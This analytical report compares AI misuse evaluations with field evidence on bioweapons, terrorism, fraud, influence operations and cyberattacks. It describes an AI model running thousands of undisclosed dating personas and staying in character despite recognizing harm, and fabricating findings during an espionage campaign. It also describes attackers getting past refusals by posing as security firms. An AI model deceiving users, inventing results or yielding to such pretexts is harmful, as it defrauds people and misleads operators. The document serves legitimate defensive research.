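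Blocking also had less effect than the first case might suggest. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later arranged for more permissive models to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Claude itself went on to help edit papers from the same research. A test of Claude's safeguards would have counted the original refusal as a success.

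It is still unclear whether anyone in these cases was working towards a weapon. Investigators had to judge from context, such as a link to a military institute, attempts to hide the user's location, or an instruction to keep progress reports vague. Each has an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research, and a laboratory may be vague to protect unpublished results. But scientists may also be sincerely mistaken about the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

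Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, has said the company does not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* quotes him calling such cases "an incredibly nuanced situation".

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't report how many had that potential, or what the same search would find at universities in friendly countries, so readers can't tell whether the proportion of dual-use work is unusual.

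Outsiders can't review the individual judgements because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun objects that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

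The tests and the cases are hardest to combine because they concern different people. Both studies measured how much AI helps novices, but none of the five cases involved a novice. The scientists in the cases already had training and colleagues, and some apparently had the viruses themselves. Neither study measured how much AI helps experts. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of several weeks saves substantial time, but the work of writing grants has probably never prevented a state from making a biological weapon.

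### Terrorism

Public tests related to terrorism mostly measure safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, based one such test on "real terrorist use cases", so threat intelligence influenced the choice of questions. DW reports that the watchdog's researchers sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 AI models, and that 32% of the requests produced usable information.

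Other accounts of the same test give different figures. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's (ICCT) *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that a third of models gave helpful answers. ICCT may have mistaken the share of requests for the share of models. The share of models that failed depends on the pass mark, so the 32% figure is easier to interpret.

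The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the agency's investigators also obtained feasible attack-planning information from four widely used chatbots. Neither result measures uplift.

In May 2026, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin saw little sign that generative AI had changed what terrorists can do. They accepted that it makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but found few demonstrated cases of anything new. They argued that terrorists choose attack methods that are cheap, reliable and readily available. Terrorists were using knives and vehicles at a time when politicians were warning of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although President Obama warned of the possibility in 2009.

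Their article discusses what might keep groups from using AI. Supporters may regard AI-generated material as inauthentic, especially in jihadist movements, which prize religious authority. Members may fear that an AI company or a government is watching. A group may have no operational problem that a chatbot would solve, and a chatbot's errors could have serious consequences. Internet access is also scarce in some places with major terrorist threats, such as Chad, where it reached only 13% of people in 2025.

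Two months later, a field study challenged several of these expectations. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions had set up specialist AI units that put questions to commercial chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Interviewees described using AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviews of past operations.

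Janjeva and colleagues argued that an organisation may need to persuade its leaders and retrain its members before it can adopt AI. Boko Haram's factions seem to have done both. Religious objections don't seem to have been decisive, and one former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain of command. This may also have made poor internet access less of a problem, since only a few people needed a connection.

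The study provides much stronger evidence of adoption than of uplift. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. They may be right, but a group that loses many fighters in large assaults might learn to send fewer without AI's help, and the foreign trainers presumably brought their own expertise.

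Some of the advice also went badly wrong. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to learn a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eight made the jump and 18 died in training. A count of AI use would include this episode, even though the episode weakened the group.

The interviewees had all left the groups, and Juelich could not observe what they described. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, so much of the use they described probably involved models that companies have since replaced. The findings come from two factions of one movement, so they show that a terrorist group can organise itself around AI, but not how many others have.

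For terrorism, most of the evidence comes from criminal investigations. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) has identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. The plotters police catch are not a representative sample, and careful ones may delete their chats. Many people now use chatbots every day, so some plotters would have consulted one whether or not it helped. To judge uplift, an investigator would need to know what a suspect learned from the chatbot and whether it affected the plan.

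In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to gradually lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, while also giving counter-terrorism agencies better tools. Juelich's findings are compatible with this, but suggest that some groups have moved faster than most observers thought.

Tests match the field evidence least closely on persistence. Boko Haram's trained users tried again after refusals, asked outside contacts for help and switched accounts. Tech Against Terrorism's headline figure is the share of requests that succeeded, so it could understate what such a group obtains over several weeks. It could also overstate the danger, because information that an evaluator considers usable may be no better than what the group already had. Juelich wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods and keep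 coming back. This would account for persistence, but it wouldn't show whether the information improves on what the group already had.

### Fraud and other crime

There is a great deal of fraud but very little information about AI's part in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a programme that combines several kinds of evidence. The institute's researchers start with risk modelling, in which they identify the areas of crime that AI could affect and the stages at which it could make success more likely or let criminals approach many more people. Specialists in serious crime and national security from across the British government advise them.

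The institute then tests models at those stages. It is particularly concerned about realistic audio, video and images, planning and reasoning, and agents that could run a crime with little supervision. Its evaluations therefore go beyond text and include deception in which the system must respond to a victim as the conversation develops. It also plans to test consumer apps built on AI models, such as image editors, because criminals may use these apps instead of the underlying models.

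To gather evidence on behaviour, the researchers search anonymised usage data for signs of misuse and attempts to get around safeguards. They also hold exercises in which specialists act as criminals and try to get help from a model. The specialists may think of approaches that an AI researcher would miss, and their findings influence the design of the automated tests. In principle, this sequence applies the approach of Google DeepMind's hacking framework to crime, with serious-crime specialists in place of Mandiant's investigators.

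The institute has described the approach without giving results, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Each source also has a predictable weakness. Anonymised data protects users but makes it hard to link a user's request to a later crime. Specialists who play criminals know the crimes that the authorities have already investigated, so they may miss new ones. An evaluation can show that a model produces a convincing voice, but not how many people would send money after hearing it.

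One case in Anthropic's September report gives an idea of what AI adds to deception. GTG-15001, a China-based app studio, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, run by Claude, chatting with at least 25,000 people. The personas had instructions never to disclose that they were automated. Users bought in-app coins to keep talking to them.

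Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Matching that output would take about 175 workers, each writing a message every 30 seconds for eight hours a day. The studio still recruited real people and mixed them into the feed, roughly one for every three AI personas. These recruits made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine.

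In this case, usage records show a bottleneck that a test of written conversation would miss. Claude could already keep thousands of conversations going, but the studio relied on people to appear on live video. If AI systems could do that convincingly, the studio might need far fewer workers, so the institute's interest in audio, video and live interaction seems justified.

The case also shows how safeguards can fail even when a model recognises harmful requests. No single conversation revealed the payment scheme, and the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Investigators could see the fraud only by looking at many accounts together, including how the apps changed their behaviour during app store review.

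Anthropic reports how many people talked to the personas, but not how many paid, how much they paid, or whether they would have paid a dating service that used human impostors. As with phishing, losses may not rise as much as the number of convincing messages. The bank, the app store and the victim each have part of the information needed to measure losses, but the AI company usually has none of it.

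### Influence operations

An influence operation is a covert attempt to manipulate public opinion, usually by hiding who is behind the message. To succeed, its operators need to produce persuasive material, get it in front of people, and change what those people believe or do. Most tests cover producing the material, while reports on real operations deal mainly with distributing it.

Experiments suggest that language models write persuasive political messages. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin cite a 2024 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who found that messages from GPT-4 changed people's views, but that tailoring them to each reader made no measurable difference overall. Participants in such experiments have agreed to read the messages. In ordinary life, people ignore most of what they see, interpret the rest through existing beliefs and discuss it with people they trust.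 AI also lets everyone else produce more material, so each influence operation has to compete harder for attention.

Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations. The company judged their reach using the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The following five cases show that the amount of material an operation produces is a poor guide to how many people it reaches.

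| Operation | Output | Distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency working for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 invented news sites, with matching accounts on X | Two |
| Turkish technology company targeting Malaysian voters | Rewritten news and fabricated dossiers | A fake news site and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting an opposition party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
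| Three Iranian state-aligned accounts | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Iranian messaging platforms and international social media | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | An FM radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |

The French network published many articles, but most drew little visible response. The Russian operation, by contrast, had a radio station. In general, Anthropic found that material reached the most real people when state media distributed it. This suggests that distribution limits these operations more than writing does, and that a model that writes better articles does little to improve distribution.

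A difference of one category between ratings may mean little. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi material spread beyond the accounts that posted it, but still rated it above the Malaysian operation, which also used several platforms without reaching a wider audience. The ratings are also low partly because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

A high rating also does not mean that AI was responsible for the reach. Investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the radio station in 2017, years before ChatGPT, so it would have had listeners without Claude. The operation mainly gained labour. Its organiser used Claude to write scripts, draft employment contracts that required political loyalty, and score employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss.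 The Iranian groups similarly used it for planning that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. Persuasion tests do not measure this administrative help.

Anthropic can often see an operation while its organisers are still preparing it, whereas a social media company usually notices only once posts are circulating. Anthropic relies on outside researchers, public reports and data from other companies to learn what happens after publication. In the Central African case, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner started the investigation, and that project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic could not combine usage records with outside evidence as closely in its biological cases.

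Measures of reach can be faked. The Malaysian platform let its operators set how many artificial views a politician's account would receive, and one request was for a million. Its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them. An analyst who used view counts to measure the audience would have included views that the operation generated itself.

Even genuine views don't measure a post's effect on readers. One Claude-written post on a Russian state-media Telegram channel had about 2,000 views. If the same text changed the minds of 5% of readers in an experiment (an invented figure), and every view came from a different person, the post would have changed about 100 minds. The number would probably be lower in practice because many followers of such a channel already agree with it.

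The same group of operators spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic traced how outlets repeated one another's stories to make them look independently confirmed, but did not estimate how the claims affected the vote. Estimating that effect would require knowing who saw the claims and how those people would otherwise have voted.

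## When tests and evidence from the field disagree

A test and an investigation can both be accurate and still give opposite impressions of a threat. For example, an experiment may show that a model writes convincing propaganda, while investigators find that hardly anyone read what a real operation published. The best-documented disagreements are in cybersecurity, where researchers have run many tests and investigators have recorded many attacks.

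### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign on 13 November and linked it to test results. Anthropic had recently argued that AI models had become useful to both attackers and defenders, citing evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months and its own observations of real attackers.

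Anthropic's investigators detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. Anthropic's full report describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* instead opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations. If a handful means three to six, the confirmed success rate was 10% to 20%. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, which may have lowered the rate by interrupting attacks that would have succeeded.

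The tests and the campaign each made up for a weakness in the other. Rising scores don't show whether a model's skill carries over from puzzles to live networks, and the campaign showed that it sometimes did. A single campaign could be the work of unusually talented people who would have succeeded without the model, but the rising scores make it more likely that the model contributed a good deal. This support is limited because a doubling measures how fast a capability is growing, not how difficult an attack the model can manage.

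During GTG-1002's campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check the results themselves, whereas the scoring software in a capture-the-flag challenge rejects a wrong answer immediately. Scores on such challenges may therefore overstate how much work a model saves an attacker.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. Its examples are consistent with this. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, while a person worked for 5 to 20 minutes. In both cases, the person accounted for at most about 14% of the working time.

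However, the estimate covers only tactical work, not the framework that gave Claude its tasks. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that people had built this framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. If so, AI would save a lot of labor for a group able to build such a framework, but this is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

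### Doubts about the campaign

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Investigators often publish indicators of compromise, such as the tools and computers that attackers used, so that other organisations can check whether the same group attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that Anthropic's report included none, which left defenders unable to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company.

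Beaumont's point about techniques is consistent with Anthropic's report that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools. Beaumont and Anthropic disagreed about whether it matters that an AI agent was operating the tools.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. This is a question about uplift, and it can't be answered from the logs alone. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports harsher reactions. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers had got AI models to do what nobody else could.

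Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built something private. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted publicity to send a message to Washington.

A later outside measurement supports Anthropic's claim of rapid progress, which eases some of these doubts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months, replacing its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's figure of six months falls between the two. Over a year, doubling every 8, 6 or 4.7 months means growth by a factor of about 2.8, 4 or 5.9. The agreement is only rough, because Anthropic may not have measured the length of tasks.

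RAND's retest of its attack challenges with Claude Code and Google's discovery of the autonomous exploit_agent system have also weakened Tentler's doubt. Saade's puzzle now looks easier to explain, because a suspected Russian state group also used Claude throughout its work. Hosted models may have been good enough to justify the risk of detection.

None of this confirms that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in September 2025, when models were weaker, or establishes who the attackers were. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, a fitting choice of targets, office working hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. MITRE lists GTG-1002 as having a "likely China nexus", but its entry is based on Anthropic's own report. The entry provides none of the corroboration that SC Media described as usual for such claims: technical indicators, validation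 by third parties and statements from government agencies.

### Weak results in trials and dramatic cases in reports

RAND's trial found little reliable uplift for people attempting complete attacks. Less than a year after the trial began, Anthropic said that a lone activist, loosely organised criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge" (quoted in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). In one breach, attackers linked to ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work and obtained more than 2,100 access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours.

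The trial's use of older models is the most obvious explanation for the disagreement, but it can't be the whole explanation. The retest by Sperisen and colleagues supports it, because a 2026 agent finished the challenges that had defeated almost everyone. But GTG-1002 was active in the month when RAND's trial started, so it can't have had a much newer version of Claude than the participants. It did have agents instead of a chatbot, a purpose-built framework and professional skill.

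The retest changed both the model and the software around it. Researchers could separate their effects by running the August 2025 models through Claude Code and by giving the 2026 models to novices as plain chatbots. The software would be the main reason for the difference if the old models succeeded as agents, and the models would be the main reason if novices succeeded with the new chatbots.

Refusals explain less of the disagreement. Half of the people with AI in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had no refusals, yet almost nobody finished the harder chains. Refusals may have hidden some uplift on the easiest chain, where more people were close to succeeding. Real attackers also face refusals. GTG-1002's operators had to convince Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. A trial that randomly assigned some participants a model without safeguards would measure the effect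 of refusals directly.

Participants also had only eight hours, while Claude worked on GTG-1002's operations over several days. More time would probably have helped people who were still making progress when the trial ended, but not people who were stuck. Records of when each participant last solved something would show how many people were in each group. The eight-hour limit would matter much less to someone who let a current agent do the work.

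The way cases were selected could explain much of the contrast, even if the trial and the reports were both accurate. Anthropic chose the most notable cases from its records, while a trial estimates the effect on an average participant. Suppose one in 1,000 people who misuse AI can run a campaign like those in the report. About 78 participants in RAND's trial had AI, so even if they had resembled real attackers, the trial would have had only about a 7.5% chance of including such a person. A random sample of accounts banned for misuse would show how rare these campaigns are.

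Finally, the company reports don't compare attacks that used AI with similar attacks that didn't, so the estimates of Klein's "team of ten" and "many skilled operators" are informed guesses. Investigators may be able to reconstruct how many victims established criminal and espionage groups attacked before adopting AI, and how long each intrusion took, but they can't do this for newcomers.

The trial and the reports also measured different benefits. RAND tested whether someone could complete one attack. A skilled group that could already do so may use AI to attack forty organisations instead of four, and a completion rate would not measure that increase. The attackers' skill and their use of agents probably explain most of the disagreement, while selection makes it look larger. The retest suggests that skill matters less now than it did in 2025, but none of the reported campaigns shows what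 a complete novice has achieved against a defended network.

### Discussions on criminal forums

A study of criminal forums also found that skilled people benefited most. The researchers studied a small, recent part of CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive that holds more than 100 million posts and covers more than 15 years. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* incorrectly reports that they analysed more than 100 million posts, which is the size of the whole archive.

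Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the archive for words related to AI and kept the 97,895 discussion threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the period to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another sample of 575 to look for changes in 2026.

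Researchers found that experienced programmers used AI to save time on ordinary coding, while beginners got more use from ready-made scripts. Specialised criminal chatbots attracted a lot of interest but few reports of success. Criminals had adopted AI more effectively in work that was already highly automated, such as running social media bots, filling websites with text to earn advertising money, and some romance scams. The safeguards on mainstream models also seemed to work. From late 2024, users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

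In 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. People who discussed AI agents mostly used them for dull administrative work. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026, and they advised policymakers not to panic.

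The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years. A language model picked out 548 of the 575 threads, and Hughes and colleagues found that this method favoured long discussions of AI coding and missed uses that were more common. But their separate count of product names supports the growth in Claude's popularity, since mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026.

The forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups or states. Hughes and colleagues recognise that people may find a profitable technique and keep quiet about it, but argue that if AI had brought large gains, somebody would have started selling tools or lessons based on it. Criminal markets have usually worked that way, but AI agents may be different because there is less to sell when the software is free and a model can explain how to use it. Some forum members also reported that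 traffic was falling, which makes silence on the forums harder to interpret.

### The rise in attacks from September 2026

On 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), written for the NCSC, described what looks like a very different situation. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving AI agents built for authorised security testing. The most prominent tool was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. Some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

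The forum study and the NCSC's findings conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues' data end on 10 July, almost two months before the rise began. They studied posts on open forums, while the NCSC learned of incidents from the affected organisations, regardless of who was responsible. Both could be right if AI made little difference to most forum members before July and attackers then quickly adopted free AI agents in the autumn.

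They also agree that AI has mostly accelerated existing methods. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC still said the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability", which is consistent with its other findings because a person who can check a thousand systems in a day is more dangerous than one who can check ten, even with the same tools.

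Part of the rise could come from better detection. These agents are noisy, so defenders can recognise them fairly easily once they know what to look for. Google published guidance on Artex in October. To check this, investigators could apply the same detection rules to network records from before September. They could also count all intrusions, with or without AI. If AI-assisted attacks rose while the total stayed level, attackers may have changed tools without doing more harm.

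### What the disagreements can mean

Each combination of strong or weak test results with field evidence has several possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, little observed use | Older methods still work well enough | Attackers with access to strong models keep using their old methods |
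| | Adoption takes time | Use grows steadily although the available models stay the same |
| | Safeguards hold attackers back | Use jumps when an open-weight model reaches the same level |
| | Analysts can't see the use | Decoy systems attract many AI agents while other sources show few |
| Observed harm, weak test results | The test used weaker models or tools | Current agents pass the same test |
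| | Skilled people supplied what the model lacked | Experts succeed with the model and novices fail |
| | The harm would have happened without AI | The same group did as much damage before it used AI |
| Agreement between sources | Several reports repeat one observation | All of them trace back to the same records |
| | The sources overlook the same attackers | A source with a different view finds other behaviour |

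Software flaws were an example of high capability and little observed use in early November 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

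The NCSC's later findings suggest that attackers had little need for the new flaws because old weaknesses still let them in. If so, attackers may turn to newer flaws as organisations fix the old weaknesses. Defenders may instead have found and repaired most of the new flaws first, in which case the danger may pass. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by tracking what share of successful attacks use recently disclosed flaws, and how soon after a patch the attacks begin. A shrinking delay would be an early warning even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

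When field evidence shows harm but tests look reassuring, the best first step is probably to rerun the test with current tools, which RAND's retest showed to be quick and inexpensive. If the model still fails, researchers could reproduce the reported operation in a cyber range and have experts and novices attempt it with and without AI. If experts succeeded with AI but novices did not, that would suggest the model had depended on the experts' skill. If experts did equally well without AI, the harm may have had little to do with it.

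Agreement is harder to question because it is reassuring. If two independent reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if the second repeats the first, it is still 10%. The evaluations and the case report that Anthropic cited in November 2025 were different kinds of evidence, but they came from one company and concerned its own models. Government assessments can have a similar problem. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the agency's assessors combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. This gives them a broader view than any company has, but an industry report that agrees with their assessment may be one of its sources.

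Two studies can also share a bias even when they collect separate data. *All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, agrees with Hughes and colleagues that AI has changed less than many people expected. It divides fraud into stages and finds only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events in the two stages where criminals carry out the fraud and collect the money. Most discussion of AI was about building up capability beforehand. Fraudsters might avoid describing their crimes in public, but the other events show that they did discuss these two stages, so the low count is real evidence about this forum. However, both studies miss groups that don't use forums, and the low count can't correct for that.

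The NCSC's evidence is more independent of the forum studies because it comes from incidents. The NCSC and Hughes and colleagues both conclude that little is new, but they may agree because both miss the same groups. Skilled groups rarely discuss their work on open forums, and the attacks the NCSC described were noisy enough to notice, so neither source might detect a quiet group using AI to develop new methods. Investigators could look for such groups by searching the networks of organisations that have reported no incident, starting with likely espionage targets. If they found old weaknesses and familiar tools there too, the agreement would be much more convincing.
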